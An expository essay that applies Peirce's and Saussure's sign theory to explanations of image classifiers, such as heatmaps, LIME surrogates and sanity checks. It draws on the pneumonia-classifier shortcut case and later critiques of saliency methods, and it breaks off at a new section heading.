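# Semiotic Frameworks for Explaining Machine Learning Models

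## The basic terms of sign theory and of model explanation

Semiotics is the theory of signs. A sign is anything that stands for something to someone, such as a word, a portrait, a symptom or a fuel gauge. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who began writing on signs in the 1860s, and the Swiss linguist Ferdinand de Saussure independently founded the modern subject. An explanation of a machine learning model is a picture, text or measurement that people use to understand why the model gives the outputs it gives. The reader sees a coloured image or a list of numbers and takes it to stand for something in the model's computation, which the reader can't see directly. This makes the explanation a sign. Researchers in philosophy, human-computer interaction and computer science have therefore borrowed from semiotics, in a small and scattered literature, to work out what explanations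 of models stand for and what would make one good.

### Trained networks and the methods for explaining them

A neural network is a large calculation with adjustable numbers. The *input* is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an X-ray image. The network multiplies and adds these numbers in layers, using *weights*. Training adjusts the weights until the answers are right often enough, and afterwards they stay the same for every input. The intermediate results for one particular input are the *activations*. The last layer produces the *output*, for instance a probability that the patient has pneumonia. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes a network trained on chest X-rays that took in images of 224 by 224 pixels and contained 6,963,081 adjustable numbers. No programmer chose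 their values, and a person who reads them learns practically nothing about why one patient's score was high.

A *heatmap*, or saliency map, colours the parts of an input according to how much they contributed to the output. For image classifiers one common kind has simple mathematics. The late layers of the network keep a rough layout of the picture, as a grid of N cells, and each cell holds activations in many channels. Write Aₖ(u,v) for the activation of channel k in the cell at position (u,v), and wₖ for the weight that connects channel k to the pneumonia output. The contribution of a cell is

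M(u,v) = Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(u,v),

and in networks that average over the grid before a single final layer of weights, the score is

z = b + (1/N) Σ M(u,v),

where the sum runs over all cells and b is a constant. The heatmap colours each cell by M(u,v). As Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, point out, such a map is an exact rearrangement of the score over the picture. It contains no second opinion about the patient.

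A *local surrogate model* is a simple model that approximates the network near one input. Chapagai and colleagues built one with a method called LIME. They blanked out patches of a radiograph in 1,000 different combinations and fitted a linear formula to the classifier's responses. Each patch's coefficient in the formula is its importance.

Other methods examine the network's internal state. A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train on one layer's activations to predict a property, such as which hospital an image came from. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in the layer, though the network may not use it. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that learns to rebuild activations by combining a few *features* from a large dictionary. A feature is a direction in the activations that researchers treat as standing for something. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026),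 in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on network internals, caution that many of these features may be illusory or play no causal part. An *intervention* is a deliberate change to the network's internal state, such as setting one feature to zero, to see what effect it has. Interventions can support causal claims, which probes and heatmaps cannot do alone. A *written self-explanation* is a language model's prose account of why it gave an answer. An X-ray classifier that outputs only probabilities cannot produce one.

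### A pneumonia classifier and a metal marker

In 2018 Zech and colleagues tested whether a pneumonia classifier trained at one hospital would work at another. Their networks are small and old by present standards, but the case is simple enough to illustrate every term. They gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share of images labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

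Because of that difference, the network could score well by recognizing the hospital instead of the disease. Classifiers are usually measured by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5. On the pooled images from NIH and Mount Sinai, a rule that ignored the image and ranked patients by hospital reached 0.861. Much of the apparent skill of a network trained on both hospitals also came from telling them apart. It reached 0.931 on new images from the same pool, but only 0.805 within Mount Sinai, 0.733 within NIH and 0.815 in Indiana.

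Zech and colleagues then tested this suspicion without a heatmap. They built training sets of 20,000 patients that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. When 5% of patients at each hospital had pneumonia, the network scored 0.739 on pooled data from both hospitals and 0.732 on data from Indiana. Changing the rates to 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH strengthened the link between hospital and disease, which raised the pooled score to 0.899 and lowered the Indiana score to 0.641.

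The team trained a separate network to identify the hospital each image came from, and it was correct for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. Its heatmaps peaked on a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the field of view to mark the patient's left or right side. The well-known heatmap picture comes from this network, so by itself it is not evidence of how any network detects pneumonia.

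For the pneumonia classifier, the evidence comes from Zech's blog post about the study, *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?*, which displays heatmaps from a network trained on NIH images. Each cell shows whether that region alone would put the probability of disease above or below the rate in the population. In one image, the map is strongly negative in the upper right lung, where the signs of pneumonia are. It is positive at the edges of the image, on the printed word PORTABLE and on the side markers, which are specific to a scanner. A reasonable explanation is that technicians bring portable machines to patients who are too sick to go to the X-ray room, and such patients have more disease. Zech could not check this because the NIH data did not record which images were portable.

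Later classifiers showed similar behaviour. *Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images* (2021) describes an investigation by DeGrave and colleagues in which COVID-19 classifiers relied on regions outside the lungs for most images.

### Two parts or three

A pneumonia classifier has produced a heatmap that is warm over a marker and cold over the infected lung. Saussure's theory offers the simplest description of this map. In the *Course in General Linguistics*, which his colleagues compiled from students' notes and published in 1916, a linguistic sign has two sides, the *signifier* (a sound pattern) and the *signified* (a concept). Both are in the minds of speakers, and a convention of the language links them. On this model, the warm colour is the signifier and "this region counted in favour" is the signified. This description makes clear that a reader has to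 learn the colour code, but it leaves out the classifier, so it can't be used to ask whether the region really did count. Saussure also held that a sign gets its meaning from its differences from other signs, an idea more relevant to word vectors than to heatmaps.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce’s Theory of Signs* explains the three parts of Peirce's sign with a molehill on a lawn. The molehill is the *sign vehicle*, the perceptible thing that stands for something else. The mole is the *object*. The gardener's understanding that a mole is around is the *interpretant*, the effect the sign has when someone takes it to stand for its object. An interpretant may also be an action, such as fetching a trap, or a further sign, and Peirce later distinguished three kinds of interpretant. The gardener is the *interpreter*, in whom the interpretant arises. Peirce wrote that the object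 "determines" the sign, by which he seems to have meant that the object constrains the sign, so anything that serves as a sign of moles must in some way show the presence of a mole.

He also insisted that the relation cannot be reduced to relations between pairs, and he compared it to giving. Ann can put a book down and Ben can pick it up without Ann having given it to him. Similarly, suppose that software computes the heatmap from the classifier's activations, the warm patch catches a radiologist's eye, and the radiologist uses the classifier every day. Each pair among the heatmap, the classifier and the radiologist is then connected, but the radiologist may still take the patch for a picture of the infection. The radiologist reads the heatmap as a sign of the computation only if they take the patch to stand for what the classifier did, which is a fact about all three terms together.

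Robert Burch in 1991, and Joachim Hereth Correia and Reinhard Pöschel in 2006, offered formal proofs of Peirce's thesis. The result depends on which ways of combining relations one allows. A logician who may add new entities can replace Peirce's triad with an act of interpretation, linked to vehicle, object and interpreter by three two-place relations. The dispute matters little for explanations of models, because on either view a claim about what a heatmap means is incomplete until it specifies an object and an interpreter.

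In *Foundations of the Theory of Signs* (1938), the American philosopher Charles Morris used the triad to divide the study of signs into three branches. *Syntactics* studies the relations of signs to one another, *semantics* their relations to objects, and *pragmatics* their relations to interpreters. For a heatmap, syntactics covers the rule that a warmer cell ranks above a cooler one, semantics covers whether a warm cell did raise the score, and pragmatics covers what a radiologist does after seeing it. Morris regarded all three branches as abstractions from a single three-part process, so his division does not contradict Peirce's claim.

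### How a sign reaches its object

Peirce distinguished the object as the sign presents it, the *immediate object*, from the object as it really is, the *dynamic object*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with the Peirce scholar James Liszka's example of a half-full fuel tank. Someone strikes the tank, and the tone indicates that it is less than full. "Less than full" is the immediate object, and the actual level of fuel is the dynamic one. The immediate object may be incomplete, as here, or wrong. A heatmap's dynamic object is everything that the classifier computed from one X-ray. Its immediate object is a grid of 49 cells, each of which pushed the score up or down. The borders of a warm patch are rough, because the activations in a cell also depend on pixels outside it. Zech's post warns that the coloured region can be wider than the finding that caused it.

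A sign stands for its object only in some respect, called the *ground*. A cardboard paint chip stands for the paint in respect of colour, and its shape and material are irrelevant. (Peirce sometimes used "ground" for the signifying element itself.) The ground of a heatmap is location and amount. The map over the marker shows that this corner raised the score and by how much, but not whether the network responded to the letter, the brightness of the metal or the film grain around it.

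To get further, a reader needs *collateral experience*, which is acquaintance with the object from outside the sign. Someone who has never heard of side markers sees a warm patch in a corner and cannot interpret it. Zech and colleagues had the same problem. One of their networks identified without error whether an image came from Mount Sinai's emergency department or its inpatient wards. They found only after going through the images by hand that the two used machines from different manufacturers, and that the emergency department's images were stored with the colours inverted.

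Peirce also sorted signs by what connects them to their objects. An *icon* resembles its object, as a portrait does. An *index* has a real connection with its object, often a causal one, as a weathercock has with the wind. A *symbol* depends on a convention or habit, as most words do. By 1903 he doubted that anyone could find a pure icon or a pure index. The heatmap is consistent with this view because it combines all three kinds of sign. Its layout is iconic, since a patch at the upper left of the map corresponds to the upper left of the X-ray. Its colours are symbolic. It is also an index of the computation, because the software derived it from the classifier's activations and weights.

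The map's value as evidence depends on its being an index, a sign with a real connection to what it represents. A coloured overlay generated from random numbers could have the same layout and colour code but no connection to the classifier. One way to test for this connection is to replace trained weights with random ones and redraw the map. When Chapagai and colleagues did this to the final layer of a convolutional network of the same design as Zech's, the new maps were almost uncorrelated with the old (0.030 on average, where 1 would mean the same ranking of regions). The maps therefore depended on what the network had learned. The test cannot show whether readers draw the right conclusion from them.

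### What the heatmap over the marker means

With these terms, the question "what does this heatmap mean?" turns out to have several answers, and some of them are compatible.

| Interpreter | Sign vehicle | Object | Interpretant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist new to the software | The warm patch | The patient's body | "Something is wrong near the shoulder" |
| Radiologist who knows the software | The whole map | The classifier's score for this image | "The corner raised the score and the lung lowered it" |
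| Developer | The same patch on many maps | What the network learned in training | "It has picked up a shortcut" |
| Hospital statistician | The link between markers and high scores | How the hospital X-rays its patients | "The sickest patients get portable X-rays" |

The radiologist new to the software is mistaken about the object, since the patch has no bearing on the shoulder. The other readings can all be true together, but they need different evidence. A single map is enough to support the claim about one score. The developer's claim is about the network in general, and the training sets with altered pneumonia rates are much better evidence for it than any number of pictures. The statistician's claim is about people and machines in a hospital, so the hospital's records are the place to check it.

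The metal marker is also a sign, independently of the heatmap. An L is a symbol for the patient's left to the technician who places it, while Zech took it as an index of a particular scanner. Whether the classifier interprets the marker in any sense or merely reacts to it is a separate dispute.

Neither Zech nor Chapagai and their colleagues use semiotics. The vocabulary is Peirce's and the measurements are theirs.

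### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is *faithful* if it accurately describes how the model works, and *plausible* if it convinces its reader. Faithfulness concerns the relation between the sign and its object, while plausibility concerns the relation between the sign and its interpreter. People easily confuse the two because an explanation that makes sense feels correct.

The heatmap that highlights the marker is implausible but probably faithful, within limits. A radiologist who expects pneumonia in the lungs may well conclude that the heatmap software is broken. But the map's calculation ties it closely to the score, and the experiments with altered pneumonia rates showed that similar networks do use an image's origin. The implausible explanation is useful here because it exposes a fault in the classifier.

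The opposite case, in which the heatmap highlights the lung but the network is not detecting disease, is more worrying. When Zech and colleagues examined 100 NIH images cell by cell, an average of 35.7 of the 49 cells were each enough for the hospital-identification network to recognize NIH with at least 95% certainty. Traces of the hospital were present across most of the image, presumably from the scanner or the image processing. A pneumonia classifier could in principle pick up such traces from the lung region itself. Its heatmap would then be plausible and accurate about location. A radiologist who concluded that the network had found the infection would still be wrong, because that conclusion goes beyond location, which is the ground of the sign.

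Whether the classifier's decision is *correct* is another separate question. Another patient in Zech's post had possible signs of pneumonia in the lower right lung, and the network ranked the image in the top 2.5% for risk. Zech considered this prediction correct, but the heatmap was negative over two of the most suspicious areas, and its strongest positive values were along the lower edge of the image.

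Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, called the evidence mixed on whether explanation techniques can expose a model's reliance on spurious cues. Chapagai and colleagues ran a much larger test of a narrower question, whether plausible heatmaps accompany correct decisions. They trained two classifiers on NIH images and evaluated 303,768 decisions for each, across NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. They measured plausibility as the share of a map's colour that fell on the chest, divided by the share of the image that the chest occupies, so an evenly spread map scores 1. They ran no study with human readers. The ratio is a crude stand-in for a radiologist's judgement, because a map can highlight the chest and still miss the disease.

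Between 47% and 66% of the findings that the classifiers flagged were false alarms, and the maps hardly helped to detect them. For the convolutional network, the median ratio was between 1.55 and 1.67 at every site, for both correct and wrong flags. As a detector of wrong flags, the ratio scored 0.484 at NIH, where 0.5 is guessing. It scored 0.618 in Hanoi, but the relation between the ratio and errors was the reverse of that at NIH, so a check tuned at NIH made error detection in Hanoi worse. The paper attributes much of this reversal to the different mix of findings at the two sites. In its account, a false alarm comes from strong apparent evidence, which lies in the chest just as it does when the disease is real. The classifier's own confidence was a better guide, though a modest one. In Hanoi, 56.6% of the convolutional network's flags were wrong. Keeping only the more confident half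 reduced this to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most plausible maps reduced it to 50.3%.

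## What serves as the sign, and what it is a sign of

Four readers took the heatmap over the metal marker to stand for four different things. The sign vehicle can vary as well as the object. People treat a network's internal states or explanations as signs, and sometimes they treat a whole trained network as a sign of the part of the world its training data came from. A sentence such as "the model represents the beak" could have any of these meanings, and evidence that supports it in one sense may give it no support in another.

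### Three relations and the chain between them

In the example below, an image classifier labels a photograph "junco", the name of a small North American songbird. Each row gives one complete sign relation.

| What acts as the sign | Object | Sign vehicle | Interpretant |
|---|---|---|---|
| An internal state | The bird in front of the camera | A pattern of activations in one layer | A researcher's judgement that the layer registers a beak |
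| An explanation | The computation that produced the label | A heatmap | A user's belief that the label depended on the beak |
| The whole model | How species of bird look in photographs | The trained network | A biologist's hypothesis about what separates juncos from sparrows |

A heatmap's relation to the classifier can fail separately from the classifier's relation to birds. The heatmap may accurately show what the classifier relied on even though the classifier has learned nothing useful about birds. It may also highlight the wrong part of the image when a layer in the classifier responds reliably to beaks.

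Signs can also form chains. *Making Meaning* (2019), which applies Peirce's triad to machine learning agents, gives the example of smoke as a sign that people are nearby. Smoke has this meaning only because smoke is associated with fire, fire is associated with people, and an agent relates both associations to its own experience. If lightning started the fire, the smoke is still a good sign of fire but a poor sign of people.

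Jiang and Chen (2026), in *On Semiotic-Grounded Interpretive Evaluation of Generative Art*, offer a notation for such chains. They write a single sign relation as ξ = (o, s, i), for object, sign vehicle and interpretant, and they write the interpreter as a function η, so that i = η(s). The interpreter never has the dynamic object in hand. It reconstructs an immediate object ô from the features g that serve as the ground, ô = σ(g; η), and two interpreters can therefore get different objects from the same features. A chain forms when someone or something turns an interpretant into a new perceptible thing, a step that Jiang and Chen call reification and write as ρ:

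s₂ = ρ₁(i₁), s₃ = ρ₂(i₂), and so on.

In one example, a person with an artistic intention o₁ writes a prompt s₁. An image generator η₁ encodes the prompt as an internal representation i₁ and produces a picture s₂, which a viewer η₂ interprets.

The notation carries over to explanations with little change. The bird is o₁ and the photograph is s₁. The classifier η₁ turns the photograph into activations i₁, and heatmap software ρ₁ turns those into a coloured picture s₂. A user η₂ looks at the picture and forms a belief i₂, perhaps that the classifier relies on beaks. The user then puts the belief into a report s₃, and a manager who reads it decides whether to buy the software. (Calling the classifier an interpreter merely follows Jiang and Chen's usage for the image generator.)

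In the ρ steps of this chain, someone has to choose a colour scale, decide whether positive and negative contributions get different colours, and enlarge a coarse grid to the size of the photograph. None of these choices comes from the classifier, and the one about positive and negative contributions matters a good deal.

Jiang and Chen's measure of a chain's quality does not carry over to explanations. They define quality as −Δ(o₁, o_N), where Δ is the distance between the first object and the last. This suits art, where they want the viewer to recover what the creator meant. In an explanation, the object is supposed to change from the bird to the classifier's computation. A user who ends up back at the bird has mistaken the heatmap for a picture of what makes a junco a junco. The radiologist who saw a problem near the shoulder made the same mistake.

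Some of the literature does assign a class of sign to a model's internal states. An embedding is the list of numbers a language model uses to represent a word or passage. *Epistemology of Generative AI* (2026) classifies it as an index in Peirce's strict sense because a causal and statistical process, not a convention, fixes its position. The paper extends an argument by Weatherby and Justie (2022), who called neural networks "indexical AI" that points instead of describing.

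This seems right about the connection, but it doesn't settle what the object is. Training connects the embedding of "junco" with sentences in which people wrote the word. Those sentences are connected with birds only to the extent that their writers were, just as the smoke was connected with people only through the fire. If most writers repeated the same error about juncos, the embedding would be an excellent index of the error. The junco classifier is more directly connected with the bird, since light from the bird helped cause the activations. But light from the branch and the sky also helped cause them, so a causal connection alone does not establish that the activations stand for the bird.

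### Models as signs of their domain

Semioticians have studied the relation between a whole model and its domain for longer, though mostly for scientific models. In *The semiotics of models*, Nöth (2018) reconstructs what kind of sign a model is in Peirce's terms, since Peirce never discussed models explicitly. Nöth's examples include a labelled drawing of a plant cell, an equation for a lens and Adam Smith's description of the economy. He begins from Peirce's remark that "representation" and "sign" are synonyms, which means that a model is a sign because it represents something.

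He then argues that no model can be an index alone, because a model has to show what its object is like. A fire engine's siren or a church bell only draws attention to something. So every model involves an icon, either in itself or in the interpretant it produces. Peirce divided icons into three kinds. An *image* shares simple qualities with its object, as a scale model shares proportions and colour. A *diagram* shares relations between parts. The letters in the lens equation 1/f₁ + 1/f₂ = 1/f₀ stand in the same relation to one another as the three focal distances do, though the equation looks nothing like a lens. A *metaphor* shows a parallel with something else, as when engineers describe electricity as a fluid that flows against resistance.

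An icon alone cannot inform anyone either. Nöth imagines the drawing of the plant cell without its words and pointer lines. It would still show that something looks like this, but not what that something is. In the labeled drawing, each word and its line pick out a subject ("the nucleus"), and the drawing supplies the predicate ("looks like this"). Only the combination is informative, so Nöth concludes that informative models are hybrid signs in which a diagram incorporates indices and symbols.

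Adam Smith's invisible hand is a harder case because the model consists entirely of words. Nöth explains it with Peirce's phrase "sign overlying sign". The words are symbols, but a reader who understands them forms a mental picture, which is an icon. So the class of the sign can change between the vehicle and the interpretant.

*Modelling as Semiotic Process* (Ciula and colleagues, 2023), a chapter on computer models in the humanities, adopts a related account by Kralemann and Lattmann (2013). On that account, models are icons because they relate to what they represent mainly through similarity. Something is a model only when someone takes it as one in a particular setting. The similarity depends partly on the actual properties of the model and its object, and partly on theory, language and convention.

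Calling a trained network a model does not settle whether it is one in this sense. A bird classifier that triggers a camera whenever it scores a junco highly works like the siren, and it can be treated as just an index. To treat it as a model of birds, someone must suppose that relations inside the network correspond to relations among birds, and must be able to read them. Peirce, as quoted by Nöth, distinguishes an icon by the fact that one can observe it directly and discover truths about its object beyond those that sufficed to construct it. An engineer can do that with the lens equation, but a person who observes several million weights discovers almost nothing. The network may well be a diagram of its domain, but no human can read it directly, and many explanation methods are attempts to draw a smaller, legible diagram in its place.

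### Icons, indices and symbols among explanation methods

Nöth explains that Peirce treated formulas as icons and words as symbols, and *Epistemology of Generative AI* classifies embeddings as indices. The sorting of explanation methods below extends the terms used by Nöth and by Ciula and colleagues to new cases. Neither source proposes this sorting, so each assignment depends on the argument given for it.

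A local surrogate model is a *diagrammatic icon*. The linear formula that LIME fits has the form

score ≈ b + c₁z₁ + c₂z₂ + … ,

where zⱼ is 1 if patch j of the photograph is visible and 0 if it is blank. The formula doesn't look like a network. But if c₁ is twice c₂, then uncovering the first patch should raise the network's score by about twice as much as uncovering the second. The surrogate also passes Peirce's test, because a user can work out the effect of a combination of patches that the software never tried. It has an indexical side too, since the software fitted the coefficients to the network's actual responses.

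Seeing the surrogate as a diagram makes its failures easier to describe. Ciula and colleagues discuss maps that scholars draw from historical texts. A map can easily show that "A is north of B", but not that "either A or B is on the border", and trying to draw the second statement shows how much the text left open. A linear formula has the same limitation. Suppose either the beak or the white tail feathers is enough for the classifier, and having both adds nothing. No coefficients can reproduce this, because the formula can only add the two effects.

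A gradient heatmap is a would-be index laid over an icon. The basic version computes E(x) = ∂S/∂x, where S is the score for one class and x is the list of pixel values. Each entry measures how much the score would change if that pixel changed slightly. Software displays the result as a picture, often on top of the original photograph. A photograph of a bird is an icon of the bird, and anyone can recognize the bird in it. The coloured layer is meant to be an index of the computation, but that connection has to be tested before the layer counts as one. Because the layer and the photograph have the same outline, a viewer may credit the layer with a clarity that comes from the photograph.

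A written label is a *symbol*. When a researcher names a feature "beak detector", only the conventions of English connect the words with beaks, and only the researcher's decision connects them with the feature. The interpretant, however, is likely to be an icon, because the reader imagines a beak, just as a reader of "the invisible hand" imagines a hand. The evidence for the name may have been much weaker than that image suggests, such as a few dozen photographs containing a dark curved edge. Unlike a gradient, the name stays the same if someone retrains the network and the feature changes.

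### Testing whether a heatmap is an index

A weathercock that has rusted in place still points the right way on some days, so detecting the rust requires checking whether it turns when the wind changes. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer et al., 2018) applies the same reasoning to heatmaps, without using semiotics, by changing the model drastically and checking whether the map changes.

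In the first test, Adebayo's team randomized a network's weights, both cumulatively from the output layer back towards the input and one layer at a time. Chapagai and colleagues later used this test on a final layer. The networks were Inception v3, a large classifier of everyday photographs, and small networks for handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and pictures of clothes (Fashion MNIST). Adebayo's team compared the maps before and after randomization by rank correlation and two measures of visual similarity. In the second test, they shuffled the labels of the training data and trained a new network until it had memorized more than 95% of them. This network does no better than guessing on new images, so an explanation of how images relate to labels ought to look different from one for a network trained on the true labels.

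The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed in both tests. Grad-CAM weights a layer's channels by their gradients and adds them up, much like the map M(u,v) defined earlier. *Guided backpropagation* did not pass. It calculates backward as the gradient does but sets negative values to zero at many points, which gives crisp and attractive pictures. Its maps did not change however much of the network the team randomized, and a variant that combined it with Grad-CAM failed too. After training on shuffled labels, the guided maps changed visibly but still marked most of the digit as relevant and would have looked plausible to a casual viewer.

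Two other methods gave mixed results. *Gradient times input* multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value, and *integrated gradients* adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. In the maps for the example photograph of a junco, the bird's outline was still visible after the team had randomized several blocks of layers, because multiplying by the input copies the input's shape into the map. This copying is most obvious for white digits on a black background of zeros. When the team ignored whether values were positive or negative, the old and new maps stayed similar. When they kept the signs, the rank correlation between the maps fell to zero almost as soon as they had randomized the top layers. The colour scheme, which belongs to the ρ step and not to the classifier, therefore partly determined whether these maps appeared to depend on the model.

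Adebayo and colleagues found that the failed maps looked strikingly like the output of an edge detector, a filter that finds outlines in a picture without using a trained model. They also cite a theoretical analysis by Nie and colleagues, who concluded that guided backpropagation partly recovers the input image. In Peirce's terms, the guided map in these tests was an icon of the photograph, though people had taken it for an index of the network.

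The tests behind these 2018 results soon met objections. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) accept that a useful map must depend on the model, but argue that the choice of tasks distorted the results. Because an MNIST picture contains only a single digit, a map for an untrained network may highlight that digit, just as a good map for a trained network does. The agreement between the two maps is then no evidence against the method.

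They put this as a problem of confounding. The task T determines what the trained model learns and also which images the test uses, so it influences the map by two routes. To isolate the effect of the model, one has to compare maps within each task and average over tasks:

Λ(x) = Σₜ [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)] · P(T = t | X = x).

Here S(x; Mₜ) is the map of image x for a model trained on task t, M′ is the untrained model, and the probability is that of task t given the image. The original test includes only the ordinary task in this sum. Yona and Greenfeld added tasks for which they knew the right answer. In one, they deleted half of the digit in half of the images and trained a network to detect whether anything was missing. In another, they added a rectangle or a circle to some of the digits and trained two networks on the same kind of picture, one to identify the shape and one to identify the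 digit, both with 99% accuracy. In the third, they joined pairs of small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one photograph in each pair determined the label. In their examples, guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object every time, and its maps differed clearly from those of the untrained network.

The pair of networks for shapes and digits is the best evidence here, since the map moved to a different object when the network's task changed. Guided backpropagation therefore depends at least partly on the model. But the objection does not explain away the original finding. When Adebayo and colleagues randomized the weights, plain gradients did change on the same networks and images, so the network's sensitivities had changed in a way that guided backpropagation did not show. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021),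 another re-examination, similarly reports that all the methods that leave the gradients unmodified were sensitive to randomization, although the outcome also depended on the randomization technique. Whether a heatmap method works as an index seems to depend on which differences between networks are in question. Guided backpropagation responds to some and misses others, so a user needs to know which ones it can detect.

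Yona and Greenfeld also reach a conclusion that has held up better than either side's verdict on particular methods: passing the check is necessary, but perhaps too weak a condition to separate good methods from bad. Suppose, for example, that a program seeds a random number generator with a network's weights and covers the photograph with the resulting noise. Any change in the weights changes the picture completely, so the program would pass the weight test. Its output has a real connection with the network but is useless as an explanation, because no reader could learn anything from the noise about what the network does.

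Researchers still use the check, sometimes to support stronger claims than it can justify. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) introduces an image classifier with built-in maps and randomizes its layers as Adebayo and colleagues did. The maps from before and after randomization had little in common, and the paper says this suggests that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". The low similarity supports only the weaker claim that the maps depend on the model's weights.

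Even when a saliency map depends on the model in the right way, it can be unclear what the map is a sign of. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) observe in *Rethinking Saliency Maps* that researchers still do not agree on what such maps are for. A map could be meant to answer "why husky?", "why husky and not shih-tzu?" or "why dog?". A highlighted patch over pointed ears might answer the second question but be irrelevant to the third. Elisha and colleagues found that existing measures of faithfulness mostly test the first kind of question and neglect contrastive questions and those about broader categories. A user who sees a map without its question cannot tell which one it answers.

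### Supersigns and falling entropy

In *Semiotic Aggregation in Deep Learning*, Muşat and Andonie (2021) look for a sign process inside the network and try to measure it. To their knowledge, this was the first use of computational semiotics to interpret deep networks. They start from Peirce's triad but take their working concepts from Max Bense and Helmar Frank, two German theorists who combined semiotics with information theory.

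Frank called the merging of signs into larger ones *superization*, and the results *supersigns*. Superization takes two forms. In *class formation*, different signs come to count as one, as all the handwritten and printed forms of the letter "a" do. In *compound formation*, signs combine into a whole, as letters do into words. Muşat and Andonie match these to the two main operations of a convolutional network, regarding *pooling* as class formation and *convolution* as compound formation. Pooling divides a grid of activations into small blocks and keeps one number for each, the largest or the average. Convolution computes each new value from a small neighbourhood of old ones, so later units respond to larger and more complex patterns.

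A theorem by Frank states that superization tends to reduce entropy, the average uncertainty about which sign will occur. The proof is sound for class formation. Four equally likely signs have an entropy of 2 bits, which drops to 1.5 if two of them count as the same sign. For compound formation, the paper relies on the inequality H(X) + H(Y) ≥ H(X,Y), which means that a pair has no more entropy than its members have in total. The inequality is true, but it doesn't show that entropy falls from one level to the next. For example, two fair coins have 1 bit of entropy each, and the pair has 2. Muşat and Andonie's own, more cautious hypothesis was that class formation would lower entropy noticeably and compound formation would affect it little.

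They did not measure the entropy of the activations themselves. At each layer they computed a Grad-CAM heatmap, rescaled it to grey levels from 0 to 255, and measured how disorderly the picture was. If p(g,g′) is the probability that a pixel has grey level g and its neighbour at distance (k,l) has level g′, the entropy of the pair is

H(k,l) = −Σ p(g,g′) log p(g,g′),

summed over all pairs of levels. With H(0) for the entropy of single pixels, the relative measure is

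H_R(k,l) = [H(k,l) − H(0)] / H(0),

and the final figure is the average of H_R over the four immediate neighbours: left, right, above and below. The numerator is the uncertainty that remains about a neighbour once the pixel itself is known. A value of 1 means that knowing a pixel is no help in predicting the one beside it, and a value near 0 means that it settles the matter. In plain terms, the measure is low for smooth pictures and high for grainy ones.

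Muşat and Andonie applied it to AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet50, three image classifiers from the 2010s, using photographs of beavers from the ImageNet collection. They also measured a small network that had no pooling or other reduction of the grid, which they had trained to about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images. For every network, they included a version with random weights. The table gives the values at the first and last layers they report.

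| Network | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.683 → 0.311 | 0.682 → 0.304 |
| VGG16 | 0.852 → 0.313 | 0.785 → 0.344 |
| ResNet50 | 0.785 → 0.285 | 0.657 → 0.302 |
| Small network without pooling | 0.427 → 0.442 | 0.595 → 0.580 |

Muşat and Andonie read the steep fall in the standard networks' entropy as the formation of supersigns, mainly by class formation, but their numbers fit a much simpler description, in which the fall reflects the architecture. In the trained AlexNet, the three pooling layers account for 93% of the decline, and the network without pooling shows no clear decline. Networks that had learned nothing also showed almost the same pattern as trained ones. This comparison is in effect the weight test of Adebayo and colleagues, applied to the entropy curve instead of the heatmap, and AlexNet's curve fails it. The curve is an index of the architecture and only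 weak evidence of what the network learned in training.

Training made some difference elsewhere. The trained ResNet50 fell by 0.50 and the untrained one by 0.36, with a similar gap for VGG16, mostly because the trained networks started higher. The trained version of the small network had lower values than the untrained one at every layer, but the trained ResNet50 had higher values at every stage except the last. Because the direction was inconsistent and the large networks were tested on only one class of photograph, it would be rash to interpret the difference. In a further comparison, using kangaroo photographs from another collection, Caltech101, AlexNet ended at 0.308 before any training on that collection and at 0.307 after it.

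Pooling should also lower this measure even if no signs merge, because it shrinks the grid, in AlexNet from 55 by 55 cells to 6 by 6. If the software enlarges such a coarse grid to the size of the photograph, it fills the space with gradual transitions, which make neighbouring pixels easy to predict. If it measures the small grid directly, there are too few pairs of cells to estimate the probabilities well, which also lowers the figure. By a rough calculation, pure noise in 256 grey levels would score about 0.45 on a 55 by 55 grid and less than 0.1 on a 13 by 13 grid.

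A deeper difficulty is that the measure has no term for an object. It concerns only how the parts of the sign vehicle relate to one another, which Morris would have called syntactics. If the warm patch moved from the beaver to the river bank behind it and kept its shape, the entropy would stay practically the same. So a low value can't show that a supersign stands for a beaver, or for anything else. Networks may still build something like supersigns, since later layers respond to more complex patterns than early ones, but evidence for that has to come from what the units respond to and what they do in the network.

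Muşat and Andonie also used the measure to shrink a network. They trained VGG16 on CIFAR-10, removed a layer at which the entropy did not fall, retrained, and repeated the procedure. Eight removals reduced the network from 15.2 million adjustable numbers to 2.1 million, while accuracy went from 89.55% to 89.49%. On CIFAR-100, a harder collection with more categories, the small version scored 63.78% against 62.61% for the original. This is a good engineering result but weak support for the semiotic reading, because VGG16 is far larger than the task requires and the experiment did not test removing layers at random or by another rule. The order of removal also mattered. Removing small early layers first lowered accuracy by 2% by the third removal, while starting with the large later layers barely lowered it, so the entropy rule alone did not identify which layers could be removed without losing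 accuracy.

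## What an explanation produces in its reader

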